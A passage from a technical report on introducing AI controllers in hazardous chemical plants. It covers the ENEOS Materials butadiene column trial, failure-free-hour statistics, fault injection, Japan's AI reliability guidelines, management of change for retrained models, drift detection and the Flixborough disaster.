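The trip is worth testing just before the AI first takes control, so that the column is best protected in the weeks when the company knows least about the AI. The trip's average probability of failure over the 35 days after the test is about 0.0008, compared with 0.009 over a full year.

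### The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials

The most detailed public example of giving an AI controller authority in stages is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. The account comes from ENEOS Materials and from Yokogawa, which built the AI. Yokogawa also supported the production of Control Global's article on the case.

The difficult part of the process was a distillation column that separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. The plant had tried and failed to automate the job with ordinary feedback loops and advanced process control.

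Control Global reports that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the company looked for a process that still needed frequent manual adjustment, had useful data and a clear objective, and offered a worthwhile gain in stability, quality or energy use. He said it did not want to replace controllers that already worked well. Choosing a manually adjusted process also made the trial easier to supervise, though Sakura did not give this as a reason. An operator who already adjusts the valves every 15 minutes has time to consider each recommendation, but would not have time if adjustments were needed every few seconds.

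The project, which the Japanese government subsidised, began in August 2020, when the chemicals company JSR still owned the plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the model in it. They then compared the model's moves with live data and past operating data, including periods with problems. They checked whether the process would stay stable, the product would meet its specification and veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. They retrained the model if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

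JSR evaluated safety and considered what protection the plant would need, while Yokogawa built and maintained the AI system. This division is sensible because the plant's owner bears the consequences of a mistake.

For the next six months, the AI only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At one review every 15 minutes, operators would have had about 17,500 chances to notice a bad recommendation.

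The AI then controlled the valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 35 days, or 840 hours, nobody had to take over manually and the column made no off-specification product. However, a member of the plant's staff recalls in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that several operators phoned during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to stop it but were apparently unsure whether they were allowed to. A company should settle this before the closed-loop stage, particularly if it plans to measure success in unbroken hours, because that measure gives whoever answers such a call a reason to refuse.

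After a maintenance shutdown, the AI resumed control and ran for almost a year before the company formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI kept control stable through a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C and used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. This figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the column's liquid level. It does not measure the change in the plant's total steam use or compare the AI with a well-designed conventional controller. By 2026 the AI had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

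The companies kept the safeguards outside the AI throughout. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and the existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed active. Operators could return the column to ordinary control. Before the live run, the project team also planned how it would respond to an AI malfunction.

### What hours without a failure prove

Plant staff told Yokogawa that they considered the AI's reliability "100%". Four good years are a reason for confidence, but they support a much weaker claim about rare failures than 100% reliability.

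Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate. The probability that it gets through a time T without a failure is e^(−rate × T). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent. The rate multiplied by T is then very close to 3, so:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ T

| Time without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
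|---|---|
| 35 days (840 hours) | Up to 31 a year |
| 1 year | Up to 3 a year |
| 4 years | Up to 0.75 a year |
| 34 years | Up to 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 300,000 years | Up to 1 in 100,000 years |

The first row means that a controller averaging 31 failures a year would still have had a 5 per cent chance of completing the 35 days without a failure. It does not mean that the ENEOS controller was likely to fail that often.

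The last two rows show why the column needs independent protection. One failure in 100,000 hours is the lowest dangerous failure rate that designers may assume for an ordinary control system, and even that would take 34 years to demonstrate. If the AI were the only thing preventing a major release, the company would need 300,000 years without a dangerous failure to show that the example column met its target. With the alarm response, trip and relief valve in place, the AI may cause one demand a year on these protections, and three years without one would support that figure. Three years can be enough because technicians can test the trip and relief valve directly, instead of waiting for them to fail.

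Three years is still a long wait, and the company has to run the AI to accumulate that operating time. Until then, it can keep the AI's pressure range narrow so that a mistake is less likely to push the pressure to the trip point.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a failure. For the 35-day run, the companies reported on manual takeovers and off-specification product. Neither measure would have shown a dangerous move that the fixed rules blocked. The clean record therefore reflects how the AI, its limits and its operators performed together. To assess the AI alone, an engineer needs a count of the blocked moves, which the companies' accounts do not include.

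A clean record also applies only to the version of the model that was running at the time. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. Yokogawa's account with the staff interviews describes a new, more stable version that went into use in April 2022, after the 35-day run. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but the 840 hours and the later years were not all run with one unchanged model. If a new version behaves differently in rare situations, the count of trouble-free hours starts again from zero.

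Plants can build a record faster by combining their hours, but only if they run the same model under similar conditions. Ten columns would accumulate a 34-year record in about three and a half years. A single failure in four years would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.75 to about 1.2 a year.

### What simulation and fault injection add

A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than the real column can cover 34 years in less than two weeks. Those years would count as operating experience only if the simulated column had the same faults as the real one, at the same frequency, and responded to them in the same way. Nobody can guarantee this for rare events, because few plants have enough examples to check the simulator against.

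Fault injection is a better use of the simulator. Engineers introduce a fault, such as a failed pump, a frozen sensor reading or a lost connection, and record what the AI does. If a pump fails once in ten years, observing 300 real failures would take 3,000 years, but engineers can simulate 300 failures, spread at random across the column's operating conditions. If the AI never adds steam or delays the fallback in these tests, then by the same calculation as before, its chance of responding badly to a pump failure is at most 3 in 300, or 1 per cent. A bad response to a pump failure would then occur at most once in 1,000 years on average.

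The result covers only pump failures. It does not cover faults the engineers did not think to inject, and it is only as reliable as the simulator.

Tests in a simulator can miss the simulator's own errors, because the AI learned from the same errors. Suppose the AI moves the steam valve directly, and the simulator assumes a clean condenser, so each extra point of valve opening raises the simulated pressure by 0.05 bar. The real condenser is fouled, and each point raises the pressure by 0.08 bar. At 4.8 bar, the AI opens the valve by 4 points, which it has learned will bring the pressure to 5.0 bar. The real column reaches 5.12 bar, but the simulated one would reach 5.0 bar however many times the test was repeated.

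Engineers can reduce this danger by varying the simulator's assumptions between runs, or by testing the AI in a second simulator built by a different team. They can also check the AI against past plant data, as engineers did at Yokkaichi. However, those data only record what happened after the operators' moves, not what would have happened if the AI had made a different one. They are therefore least useful for checking new kinds of moves, which are often the source of the AI's extra profit.

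Data on abnormal conditions are scarce. In METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook on industrial safety technology from Japan's industry ministry, one company complains that some equipment has a fault once a year at most, too rarely to collect training data in a short project. The casebook suggests generating the missing conditions with process simulators and physical models. That is reasonable for training, but if engineers use the same simulator for the final test, they will have the same problem as with the fouled condenser.

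Engineers can safely inject some faults on the live plant. During the engineering review, when nobody carries out the AI's moves, they can add 0.3 bar to the copy of the pressure reading that goes to the AI and see whether the input checks reject it. In the closed-loop stage, they can disconnect the AI's server during a quiet shift and measure how long the return to ordinary control takes.

### Japan's guidelines

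Japan has had official guidance on this kind of evidence since November 2020. The second edition, *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021), starts with the purpose of the whole system, derives from it what the machine-learning component must achieve, and then sets requirements for the data, the model and its operation.

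The required level of "risk avoidance" depends on the worst result an AI mistake could have and on how far people can intervene before the mistake takes effect. Level 0 requires only ordinary quality control. The table simplifies the council's scheme, which also includes thresholds for financial damage.

| Worst result of a mistake | AI acts directly | A person or other system checks first | AI only supplies information |
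|---|---|---|---|
| Death or disabling injury | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injury that needs medical attention | Full assessment | Full assessment | Level 0.2 |
| Scratches, not easily avoided | Full assessment | Level 0.2 | Level 0.1 |
| No injury and negligible damage | Level 0 | Level 0 | Level 0 |

A full assessment applies the functional-safety standards to all the safety-related systems. The council does not allow a machine-learning component to perform a safety function rated SIL 2 or higher. If the assessment finds that the component would have to perform one, the company has to redesign the system, for example by adding independent protection.

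Under the scheme, moving from advisory to closed-loop operation changes the evidence required, even if the model stays the same. The council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) illustrates this with a model from Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC that grades pipe corrosion from photographs. Maintenance engineers normally back up its judgements with their own patrols. If they stopped checking the pipes it graded as sound, the system would move to a stricter category.

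The Liaison Council also distinguishes two kinds of protection. An external safety mechanism, such as a safety filter, corrects the AI's output. It can lower the required level by one step if it runs constantly and its design follows a safety assessment. An independent system, such as an interlock, protects the plant whatever the AI does, and engineers may consider it when judging the worst result of a mistake.

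Under this second rule, the example column belongs in the top row, because without the trip and relief valve a mistake by the AI could kill someone. An engineer who counts both safeguards might place the same mistake in the bottom row, reasoning that it would only interrupt production. But the trip fails about one time in 100, and the table doesn't account for that. The company still needs the layer of protection analysis to find out how often such mistakes may occur.

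The council also lets a company skip the full assessment if an existing hazard study has confirmed that the plant is safe. This is sound only if the study covered the AI. For the example column, a study done before the AI was installed would have assumed one demand every ten years rather than one a year.

The council requires a separate assessment for each plant, so a vendor cannot use the ENEOS record as proof for another site. It doubts that engineers can yet improve reliability by combining several machine-learning components, so having two models check each other is not enough to show that they are safe. The guidelines do not cover cyber security, hardware failures or how to manage changes.

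The guidelines and the ENEOS case are not independent evidence for each other. Masataka Masutani of JSR and Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa, who arranged the trial, had worked together on the committee that drew up the guidelines, according to Yokogawa. The project is also one of the council's seven worked examples.

### AI agents for abnormal situations at Borouge

The column at Yokkaichi needed steady adjustment all day, so the engineers got evidence every 15 minutes. Honeywell's trial with the petrochemical company Borouge at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi has the harder aim of using AI agents to handle abnormal situations in the control room.

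Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept in live production, after trials in 2025. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the results indicate potential for up to 20 per cent more efficiency, 20 per cent less downtime and up to 15 per cent lower operating costs. These figures are projections, whereas the steam saving at Yokkaichi came from a comparison with earlier operation.

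In June, Honeywell launched the product, Experion Cognition, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. Honeywell reported that the product's predictions in several pilots came an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm. Neither announcement gives the length of the Borouge trial, the number of times the agents acted or the limits on their actions. Borouge planned further demonstrations before deciding how widely to use the system. It had also begun a separate proof of concept with Yokogawa at the same site (Borouge, 2025), so it may be able to compare the two vendors' systems on the same past incidents.

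A warning of five to ten minutes would be valuable on the example column, where the operator has four minutes between the alarm and the trip if the cooling pump fails. But such a failure raises the pressure from 4.8 bar to the alarm at 5.2 bar in only two minutes. To warn the operator five minutes before the alarm, the AI would have to predict the failure three minutes before it happened. That may be possible if the pump vibrates or the water flow drops first, but not if someone closes the wrong valve. An average warning time can therefore obscure how little warning the operator gets in the most important cases.

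The agents' handling of abnormal situations can only be judged from incidents, so a quiet month adds almost no evidence. If the agents handled 30 incidents without a mistake, their chance of mishandling the next one could still be as high as 10 per cent. It is also hard to tell, when an agent cuts the feed and no alarm follows, whether it prevented a problem or wasted production. In Alhazmi's simulated tests, described earlier, there were many interventions in runs where the right decision was to do nothing. A plant can check for unnecessary interventions by recording the agent's predictions for several months without letting it act, and counting how many of the predicted alarms occur.

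### Why a trial can succeed too easily

A short trial will probably take place in calm conditions. If the example column has a serious upset once in ten years, the chance of seeing one is about 1 per cent in a 35-day trial, 5 per cent in six months of advisory running, and one in three in four years of routine use. The record is even less informative if operators disconnect the AI before every start-up, storm or feed change, because it then leaves out the most difficult periods.

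The company should therefore define each stage by the conditions it must cover, and continue the stage until it has covered them. On the example column, the closed-loop stage might have to include two changes of feed, a week of hot weather, a planned switch to the spare cooling pump and a lost connection to the AI. The year at Yokkaichi was much stronger evidence than the first 35 days because it covered the full range of seasonal temperatures.

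Advisory running can fail as a test if operators accept every recommendation, because the log does not show whether the recommendations were excellent or nobody was reading them. To find out, the company can ask operators on some shifts to write down their own setpoint before they see the AI's. It can also insert a few wrong recommendations into training simulator sessions and count how many the operators catch.

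Yokogawa and JSR advise companies in METI's casebook to explain the benefits of new technology to the staff who will use it, and to dispel their concerns one by one. This probably helps a project win their cooperation. But an operator's concern may be the first sign of a fault in the model, so the project team should record and investigate it before trying to dispel it.

The pressure to approve grows with the money already spent. Suppose the company has spent £800,000 on the AI when the supervised stage shows that it handles feed changes badly, and fixing this will take four months. That money is gone whatever the site manager decides, so it should not affect the decision, although few managers would find it easy to ignore in front of the board. The delay also has a real cost, about £480,000 over the four months if the AI would add £4,000 of output a day.

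The company can weaken this pressure by writing the pass criteria before a stage begins, when nobody yet knows which ones the AI will fail. The project's sponsor should not sign off on a stage, and the plan should include time and money for at least one return to an earlier stage. If it doesn't, the process-safety engineer who asks for a return will seem to be causing the delay.

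## Controlling changes after the AI is in service

The tests that justified the AI's first approval covered one model on one plant. Within months, engineers may want to retrain the model, the vendor may send an update, and dirt will have built up in the condenser. Plants have long required formal review and authorisation before anyone alters pipes, valves or procedures. This process, called management of change, also works for an AI controller, provided somebody recognises that a change needs review.

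### From request to closure

Suppose an engineer wants to replace the example column's model with one retrained on a full year of data. The engineer files a request explaining what will change, why, and how to reverse it. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Introduction to Management of Change*, qualified people who are normally independent of the requester then review the risks. They can authorise, amend or reject the change, and someone outside the review team often gives final approval.

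For the column, the hazard review mainly has to establish how often the new model will place a demand on the alarm, trip and relief valve. The risk calculation allows the AI one demand a year, which uses the column's whole risk target. The reviewers could run both models through the same simulated year and count how often the pressure passes 5.1 bar. If the count is 40 for the old model and 60 for the new one, demands may rise in the same proportion, to 1.5 a year. The column would then be 50 per cent over its target, so the reviewers might approve the new model only with a lower cap on its setpoint.

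After approval, staff update the operating procedures, the risk calculation and the operators' training. AIChE accepts that some updates can wait until after start-up, as long as someone tracks them to completion. Operators should complete their training before start-up, because an operator who has never seen the new model cut the steam before a storm may mistake the cut for a fault.

Just before the switch, an engineer confirms that the file on the plant's server is the one the reviewers tested, that the setpoint limits are in force and that the disconnect button works. The change request stays open until the documents are up to date and someone has compared the model's performance in its first weeks with the results expected in the request. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* recommends a written rule for deciding how deep a hazard study each modification needs. The last of its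 six study stages is a safety audit after a few months of operation.

In the United States, much of this is required by law at plants that hold more than a set quantity of a hazardous chemical. Before any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the federal rule, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires the employer to address the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the changes to operating procedures, the time period and the authorisation required. The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up.

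The rule requires a separate pre-startup review only when a modification changes the plant's process safety information, such as its safe limits or interlocks. Retraining a model can leave all of that information unchanged. A company could therefore load new weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without that review and still comply, even though the column would behave differently.

### Whether a retrained model is a replacement in kind

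The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A new valve with the same size, material and pressure rating qualifies. A new server that runs an exact copy of the approved model on equivalent hardware probably qualifies too.

The specification doesn't cover how often a retrained model will push the column towards its trip, so meeting it isn't enough for the model to qualify too, although a vendor could argue that it is. It only requires the model to write a setpoint between 4.6 and 5.0 bar and move it by at most 0.05 bar every five minutes. A model that always writes 5.0 bar, or always writes 4.6 bar, would meet it.

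Engineers could write a fuller specification that includes the number of simulated excursions above 5.1 bar and the response to 300 simulated pump failures. This would make every later review easier but, as with AI inside a trip, would still not fully define the model. Two models could meet the specification and behave differently in an untested situation.

A retrained model therefore counts as a change. Guidance in an appendix to the eCFR text supports this reading by listing "computer program revisions" among equipment changes. The same appendix allows a checklist reviewed by an authorised person when a change's effect is minor and well understood, so a retrained model does not always need a full hazard study.

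### What counts as a change

The table suggests a review for each common change to the column's AI or its surroundings.

| Change | Review it needs | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Simulator comparison with the approved model, then a period of calculating moves that nobody carries out | Reload the previous model with its settings |
| New training data | As for new weights, plus a search for faulty sensors and abnormal running in the data | Reload the previous model and keep the old data set |
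| Altered objective | Full simulator stage and hazard review, because the model may seek a new operating region | Reload the previous model |
| Altered limits | Full hazard review with a recalculated demand rate | Bring the pressure inside the old limit, then restore it |
| Vendor's remote update | Block it until the plant has tested it, then treat it as new weights | Reinstall the previous version if the vendor still supplies it; otherwise use ordinary control |
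| Changed prompt or tool permission | Repeated runs on saved situations; a full hazard review for any new permission to write to equipment | Restore the saved prompt or revoke the permission |
| Recalibrated sensor | Comparison of the model's moves before and after the correction | Keep the correct calibration and switch the AI off until engineers have checked the model |
| New feedstock | Hazard review of the material and simulator runs with its composition | Use ordinary control until the old feed is back and the new one has cleared the column |
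| Fewer operators | Workload study and timed drills on the busiest tasks | Restore the post, and disconnect the AI if the remaining staff cannot supervise it |

Sensor changes are easy to miss. If the column's pressure transmitter read 0.1 bar low throughout the training period, the model learned to associate each temperature with a pressure that was 0.1 bar too low. A technician who corrects the transmitter during routine maintenance also changes the model's input. HSE warns that a change can affect parts of the plant far from its source, and a model with 20 inputs connects the column to 20 instruments, some of them on other units. The maintenance system should mark those instruments so that technicians know to tell the control engineer.

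Staffing belongs in the table because US regulators have treated it as a possible process change for years. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a 2009 memorandum from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, on changes that result from mergers, reorganisations, staffing decisions and budget revisions. The firm suspects that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers have read the memorandum.

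Vendor updates can bypass the change control process. Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* explains that change control for software assumes a person edits the code and the version number goes up. An AI model can change without either. Besides using the contract terms that CISA recommends, the plant can check for changes by giving the controller the same 200 saved situations every night and comparing its answers with the previous night's. If neither the model nor its software has changed, the answers should be the same. A language model may vary its wording, so engineers have to compare the setpoints it proposes over several repetitions.

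### Returning to an earlier version

Rollback is quick only if the company has kept everything the old model needs, including its weights, input scaling, limits, software version and any prompt. Suppose the old model received 5.0 bar as 0.5, but the new scaling converts it to 1.0. An engineer who restores the old weights without the old scaling will be running an untested combination.

A safe rollback starts by disconnecting the AI and letting the ordinary pressure loop hold the column. The engineer then restores the complete old version, runs it on the saved situations and reconnects it only if its moves match the ones on file. Approval of the original request should also cover the rollback, so that nobody has to convene a review to undo a bad update. The plant should rehearse the rollback, because backups are sometimes incomplete.

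The old model may no longer suit the plant if the company has cleaned the condenser or changed the feed since that model last ran. Going back to it could then be worse than keeping the new one, and ordinary control is the better fallback.

Software companies often release a new model to a small part of their traffic first, which they call a canary test. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes that every retrained model in a machine learning service pass a two-stage canary test before full deployment, and be rolled back if it fails. A new model cannot control only a small share of the vapour in a single column, so the nearest equivalent is a shortened repeat of the original trial's engineering review and supervised closed-loop operation. A company with ten similar columns can try the new model on one of them first.

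### When nobody files a request

The change procedures described so far depend on someone knowing that a change is about to happen. No one submits a change request when a condenser fouls, a catalyst ages or a supplier's material gradually becomes heavier. The model remains as approved but gradually stops matching the plant. This is model drift, and management of change cannot catch it unless a measurement triggers the process.

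The model's prediction error is one useful measurement. Some learned controllers choose moves without predicting anything, so the plant may need a separate model to make the predictions. On the example column, the model could predict each hour's average pressure from the steam flow, the cooling-water flow and the water temperature. When the condenser is clean, the errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02 bar. When it fouls, the measured pressure tends to be higher than predicted.

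A single error of 0.02 bar means nothing, but a run of them does. A cumulative-sum test adds up the errors so that a small, persistent shift becomes visible. Each hour, the software divides the error by its standard deviation to get y, and calculates:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + y − 0.5)

The 0.5 is an allowance that pulls the sum back towards zero while the model is accurate. A second sum does the same for errors in the other direction. The test gives an alarm when either sum exceeds 5. In this illustration, fouling has shifted the average error by about one standard deviation:

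| Hour | Error (bar) | Error (standard deviations) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 0.036 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 0.028 | 1.4 | 5.2 |

The alarm comes in the ninth hour. None of the errors would have triggered a simple rule that flags any single error above three standard deviations.

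*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives this test's average performance. The test detects a shift of one standard deviation after 10.4 readings, compared with 44 for the simple rule. If nothing has changed, it gives a false alarm once in 465 readings, or about every 19 days with hourly data. A shift of half a standard deviation takes 38 readings to detect, because the allowance then cancels the average error and the sum rises only by chance.

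These figures assume that the errors follow a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, that the shift is sudden, and that each hour's error is independent of the last. Independence is the least realistic assumption for a process plant, because a warm afternoon or a batch of unusual feed affects several hours in a row. The ISO standard for these charts, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, treats such serial dependence as a special situation. If the correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.5 and fades steadily after that, the variance of the added-up errors grows about three times as fast as it would with independent errors, and false alarms will be much more common. Engineers should run the test on a few months of data from when the column worked well, and raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate is acceptable.

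Fouling also develops gradually, unlike the sudden shift in the textbook case. If the average error takes three months to grow by one standard deviation, the first genuine alarms will come while the shift is still small, and an engineer who investigates may find nothing wrong. Recording the direction of each alarm helps. False alarms are equally likely in either direction, so five in a row would all fall on the same side only one time in 16.

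Even a well-tuned test is too slow to replace the filter or the trip, since the AI makes about 120 moves in ten hours.

### What a drift alarm should set off

Retraining the model on recent data in response to drift can make matters worse, although *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* finds that earlier work consistently assumes it is the right response. Suppose the column's pressure transmitter has begun to read 0.3 bar low. The prediction errors grow, the alarm sounds, and an automatic system retrains the model on the false readings. The errors disappear and the alarm stops, but the true pressure is still 0.3 bar higher than the transmitter shows.

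*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* treats retraining, alerting a person and rollback as separate actions, each with its own conditions and costs. If there is evidence of drift but the conditions for retraining are not met, the system keeps the current model and alerts someone.

On the example column, the first response could be to restrict the AI's setpoint to the 4.7 to 4.85 bar range of its supervised trial and tell the operator. Even if the transmitter reads 0.3 bar low, the true pressure would then be no higher than about 5.15 bar in steady running. Next, a technician compares the transmitter with the separate one used by the trip. If the readings differ, one of the transmitters needs repair and the model may be fine. If they match, an engineer looks for a change in the plant. A fouled condenser needs cleaning, because retraining the model to work around it would leave the column with less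 cooling in an emergency. Retraining makes sense if the change is meant to last, such as a switch to a new supplier, and it goes through the normal request and review.

The first response has to be cheap because false alarms are frequent, at one every 19 days, or about 19 a year. If each one switched the AI off for a day, the company would lose £4,000 each time, or about £76,000 a year, and someone would soon turn off the test. A two-hour check with the AI in its narrower range costs at most £330 each time, or roughly £6,000 a year. A site with 50 such models would have two or three false alarms every day, and would need a higher threshold or a team to deal with them.

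*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) suggests basing the response on how bad the model's errors could now be. The method checks a small sample of recent cases against the correct answers and calculates an upper bound on the current risk. Below a set level, the system automatically makes adjustments that need few resources. Above that level, it stops relying on the model, hands the decision over and moves on to rollback or retraining. In tests, this nearly eliminated safety violations and did better than alarms alone, constant adaptation or scheduled retraining. The tests used two image collections and an artificial data stream, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a chemical plant. Handing over the decision when the bound is too high is still a good rule for the column, but automatic adjustment is harder to justify there because it changes the model without a review.

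### What unreviewed changes have done

An explosion at Flixborough in England made management of change a standard practice. It destroyed the Nypro chemical plant on 1 June 1974 and killed 28 workers. The plant had six large reactors in a row, which processed hot cyclohexane under pressure. In March, staff found a two-metre crack in the fifth reactor. Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes how the managers decided to remove that reactor and connect the fourth and sixth with a bypass pipe. Workers drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, and the plant was ready to restart four days after the decision. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* notes that nobody produced a drawing of the modification or made calculations for the bent pipe and the flexible bellows at its ends.

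Later calculations showed that the bellows were likely to fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, below the relief valve's setting of 11.0 bar. The valve had not changed, but the bypass had added a weaker part to the system the valve was supposed to protect. The relevant British standard called for a pressure test with liquid at 14.3 bar, which would probably have exposed the weakness before any cyclohexane entered the pipe. The bypass ran for almost two months without obvious trouble.

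The Court of Inquiry concluded that the modification had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant. Other explanations for the final trigger remain in dispute. The organisation had also changed without a review. The site's mechanical engineer had left in early 1974, and an electrical engineer was coordinating the maintenance department. A senior engineer at one of the plant's owners had agreed to help, but Turney reports that nobody contacted that engineer about the bypass. A company is in a similar position if its only expert on the AI controller resigns, because the remaining reviewers can still sign a change request but may no longer understand it.

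Flixborough is one extreme case. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) gives a broader view of control systems by analysing 34 incidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the primary causes:

| Primary cause | Share | Approximate number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
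| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

FMLink says about three-fifths of failures were built in before operation began, but specification, design and installation together account for 65 per cent, which is closer to two-thirds.

The 20 per cent figure is rough. Seven incidents out of 34 would be consistent with a true share of about 10 to 37 per cent, even if HSE had picked the incidents at random. The analysis also dates from 1995, though HSE considers its findings still valid. Changes could plausibly cause a larger share of incidents with AI, because a company might retrain an AI every month, while an ordinary controller may run for years with the same logic.

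Two recent American cases, neither involving AI, show that plants still make changes without reviewing them. In August 2025 an explosion at U.S. Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two people and injured 11. Workers were cleaning a gas valve with pressurised water, and water trapped between its two gates burst it. This way of cleaning valves had become normal without ever being proposed for approval. *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report on August 2025 Fatal Coke* (2026) found that employees had used it for at least three years, although the company had no written procedure for it.

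The other case concerns staffing. In November 2026, *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations* (Gross, 2026) reported that the state had fined Marathon's refinery in Martinez. The state said the company had not properly trained all of the replacement workers, which exposed them to potentially deadly hazards.

### Backlogs, temporary changes and small edits

A review process can fail by being too slow. Suppose a site receives 20 change requests a month and its engineers can review 18. After a year, 24 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about six weeks to reach the front. If retraining AI controllers then adds five requests a month, the queue grows by seven a month. A year later it holds 108 requests, and the wait is six months. By then the drift that prompted a retraining request may have changed again, and engineers will be tempted to call their changes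 minor or not to file them at all. AIChE advises sites with many changes to assign more people to the work. A board that approves an AI controller should budget for those people as well as the software.

Temporary changes need an end date. According to the eCFR appendix, they have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless they are controlled. In late 1973 the Flixborough plant switched off its reactors' stirrers to save electricity during a miners' overtime ban, found no loss of efficiency and left them off. One theory of why the bypass failed is that water collected in an unstirred reactor and then mixed suddenly with the hot cyclohexane. Tests commissioned by HSE in 2000 confirmed that such mixing can raise the pressure by almost 4 bar, enough to break the bypass.

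On the example column, a manager might get approval to raise the AI's limit from 5.0 to 5.1 bar for a week to finish an urgent order. When the week ends, the software should restore the old limit automatically but gradually, since the column may be at 5.08 bar. Engineers should also keep that week's data out of the training set, or the next model may learn to treat 5.1 bar as normal.

Staff often treat software edits as minor because they take seconds and leave no visible trace. An engineer tidying up a data feed might switch it from absolute pressure to gauge pressure, which is measured from atmospheric pressure. A reading of 4.8 bar becomes 3.8, and the AI treats this as plenty of room for more steam in the column. Changing one sentence in a prompt can matter as much. In Rosenthal's tests, a careless deletion could have removed the one instruction that kept the agent from lowering its purity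 target. The depth of a review is therefore better based on what the edit could make the steam valve do than on how much text changes.

### Frozen models and continual learning

If review takes weeks and the plant changes every day, a company may want the model to keep learning in service. *Retraining* usually means producing a new version offline, while a continually learning model adjusts its own weights as it runs. However, *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that retraining in small, constrained steps becomes continual learning in practice.

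Freezing a model has a cost. Suppose the column drifts twice a year and each retrained model needs four weeks of testing and review. If the AI is off during those weeks, the company loses 56 days of the AI's benefit, or £224,000 a year. Keeping the frozen model in use during those weeks is not necessarily safe, because it was tested before the column drifted.

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) provides the best evidence for faster updating. It describes factories where software retrains models automatically and compares several candidates in each cycle. Since 2023 the system has improved process capability, a measure of how comfortably a product stays within its specification, by 28 to 45 per cent over uncontrolled baselines. The factories had no safety incidents attributed to the models. As at ENEOS Materials, though, this record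 is partly due to the safeguards around the models, which here have five layers.

The same work also supports keeping people in the process. Its software scores each candidate control policy on whether operators are likely to trust it. Without that check, operators rejected 23 per cent of the policies that had passed the accuracy tests. A fully automatic system that tested only accuracy would have put those policies into service.

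For a hazardous column, the objections to continual learning are stronger. Weekly changes would keep restarting the count of trouble-free hours, and one week without a failure is consistent with a rate of up to 156 failures a year. That figure overstates the risk if successive versions are nearly identical, but someone would have to show that they are. A model that learns mostly from recent data can also get worse at handling conditions it seldom sees, such as the first frost after a long summer. And if the model keeps adapting to a fouled condenser, its prediction errors stay small and the drift test doesn't detect the fouling.

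Small updates can add up, just as small risks from separate projects do. If a rule lets each new version raise the average pressure by up to 0.02 bar, ten versions can raise it from 4.8 to 5.0 bar, even though each one looks almost the same as the last. That is the same rise that increased demands tenfold in the earlier example. Reviewers should therefore compare every new version with both its predecessor and the last version that had a full hazard review.

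The better choice for the example column is a frozen model that the company can replace quickly. The company can approve a retraining procedure once, including the permitted data, the tests, the largest allowed difference from the fully reviewed version and the people who sign off. A new model that stays within those terms needs only a checklist and a few days of calculating moves alongside the old one. If this cuts each review from four weeks to one, the yearly loss falls from £224,000 to £56,000. Continual learning can still be useful on the same site for forecasts that no controller uses, such as next week's steam demand, where a bad update wastes some money and someone can correct it the next day.

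## Who may override the AI or stop the plant

Even a fast change review takes days. If the AI on the example column starts making strange moves at three in the morning, the people on shift have to deal with it, so they need to know in advance what they may do without asking. At Yokkaichi, several operators were unsure what they were allowed to do and had to phone.

### Different ways to intervene

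"Override" can refer to several acts that affect the plant very differently. The table shows one way to assign authority for each act on the example column (the details are illustrative).

| Power | Effect on the column | Who normally holds it | Permission needed? |
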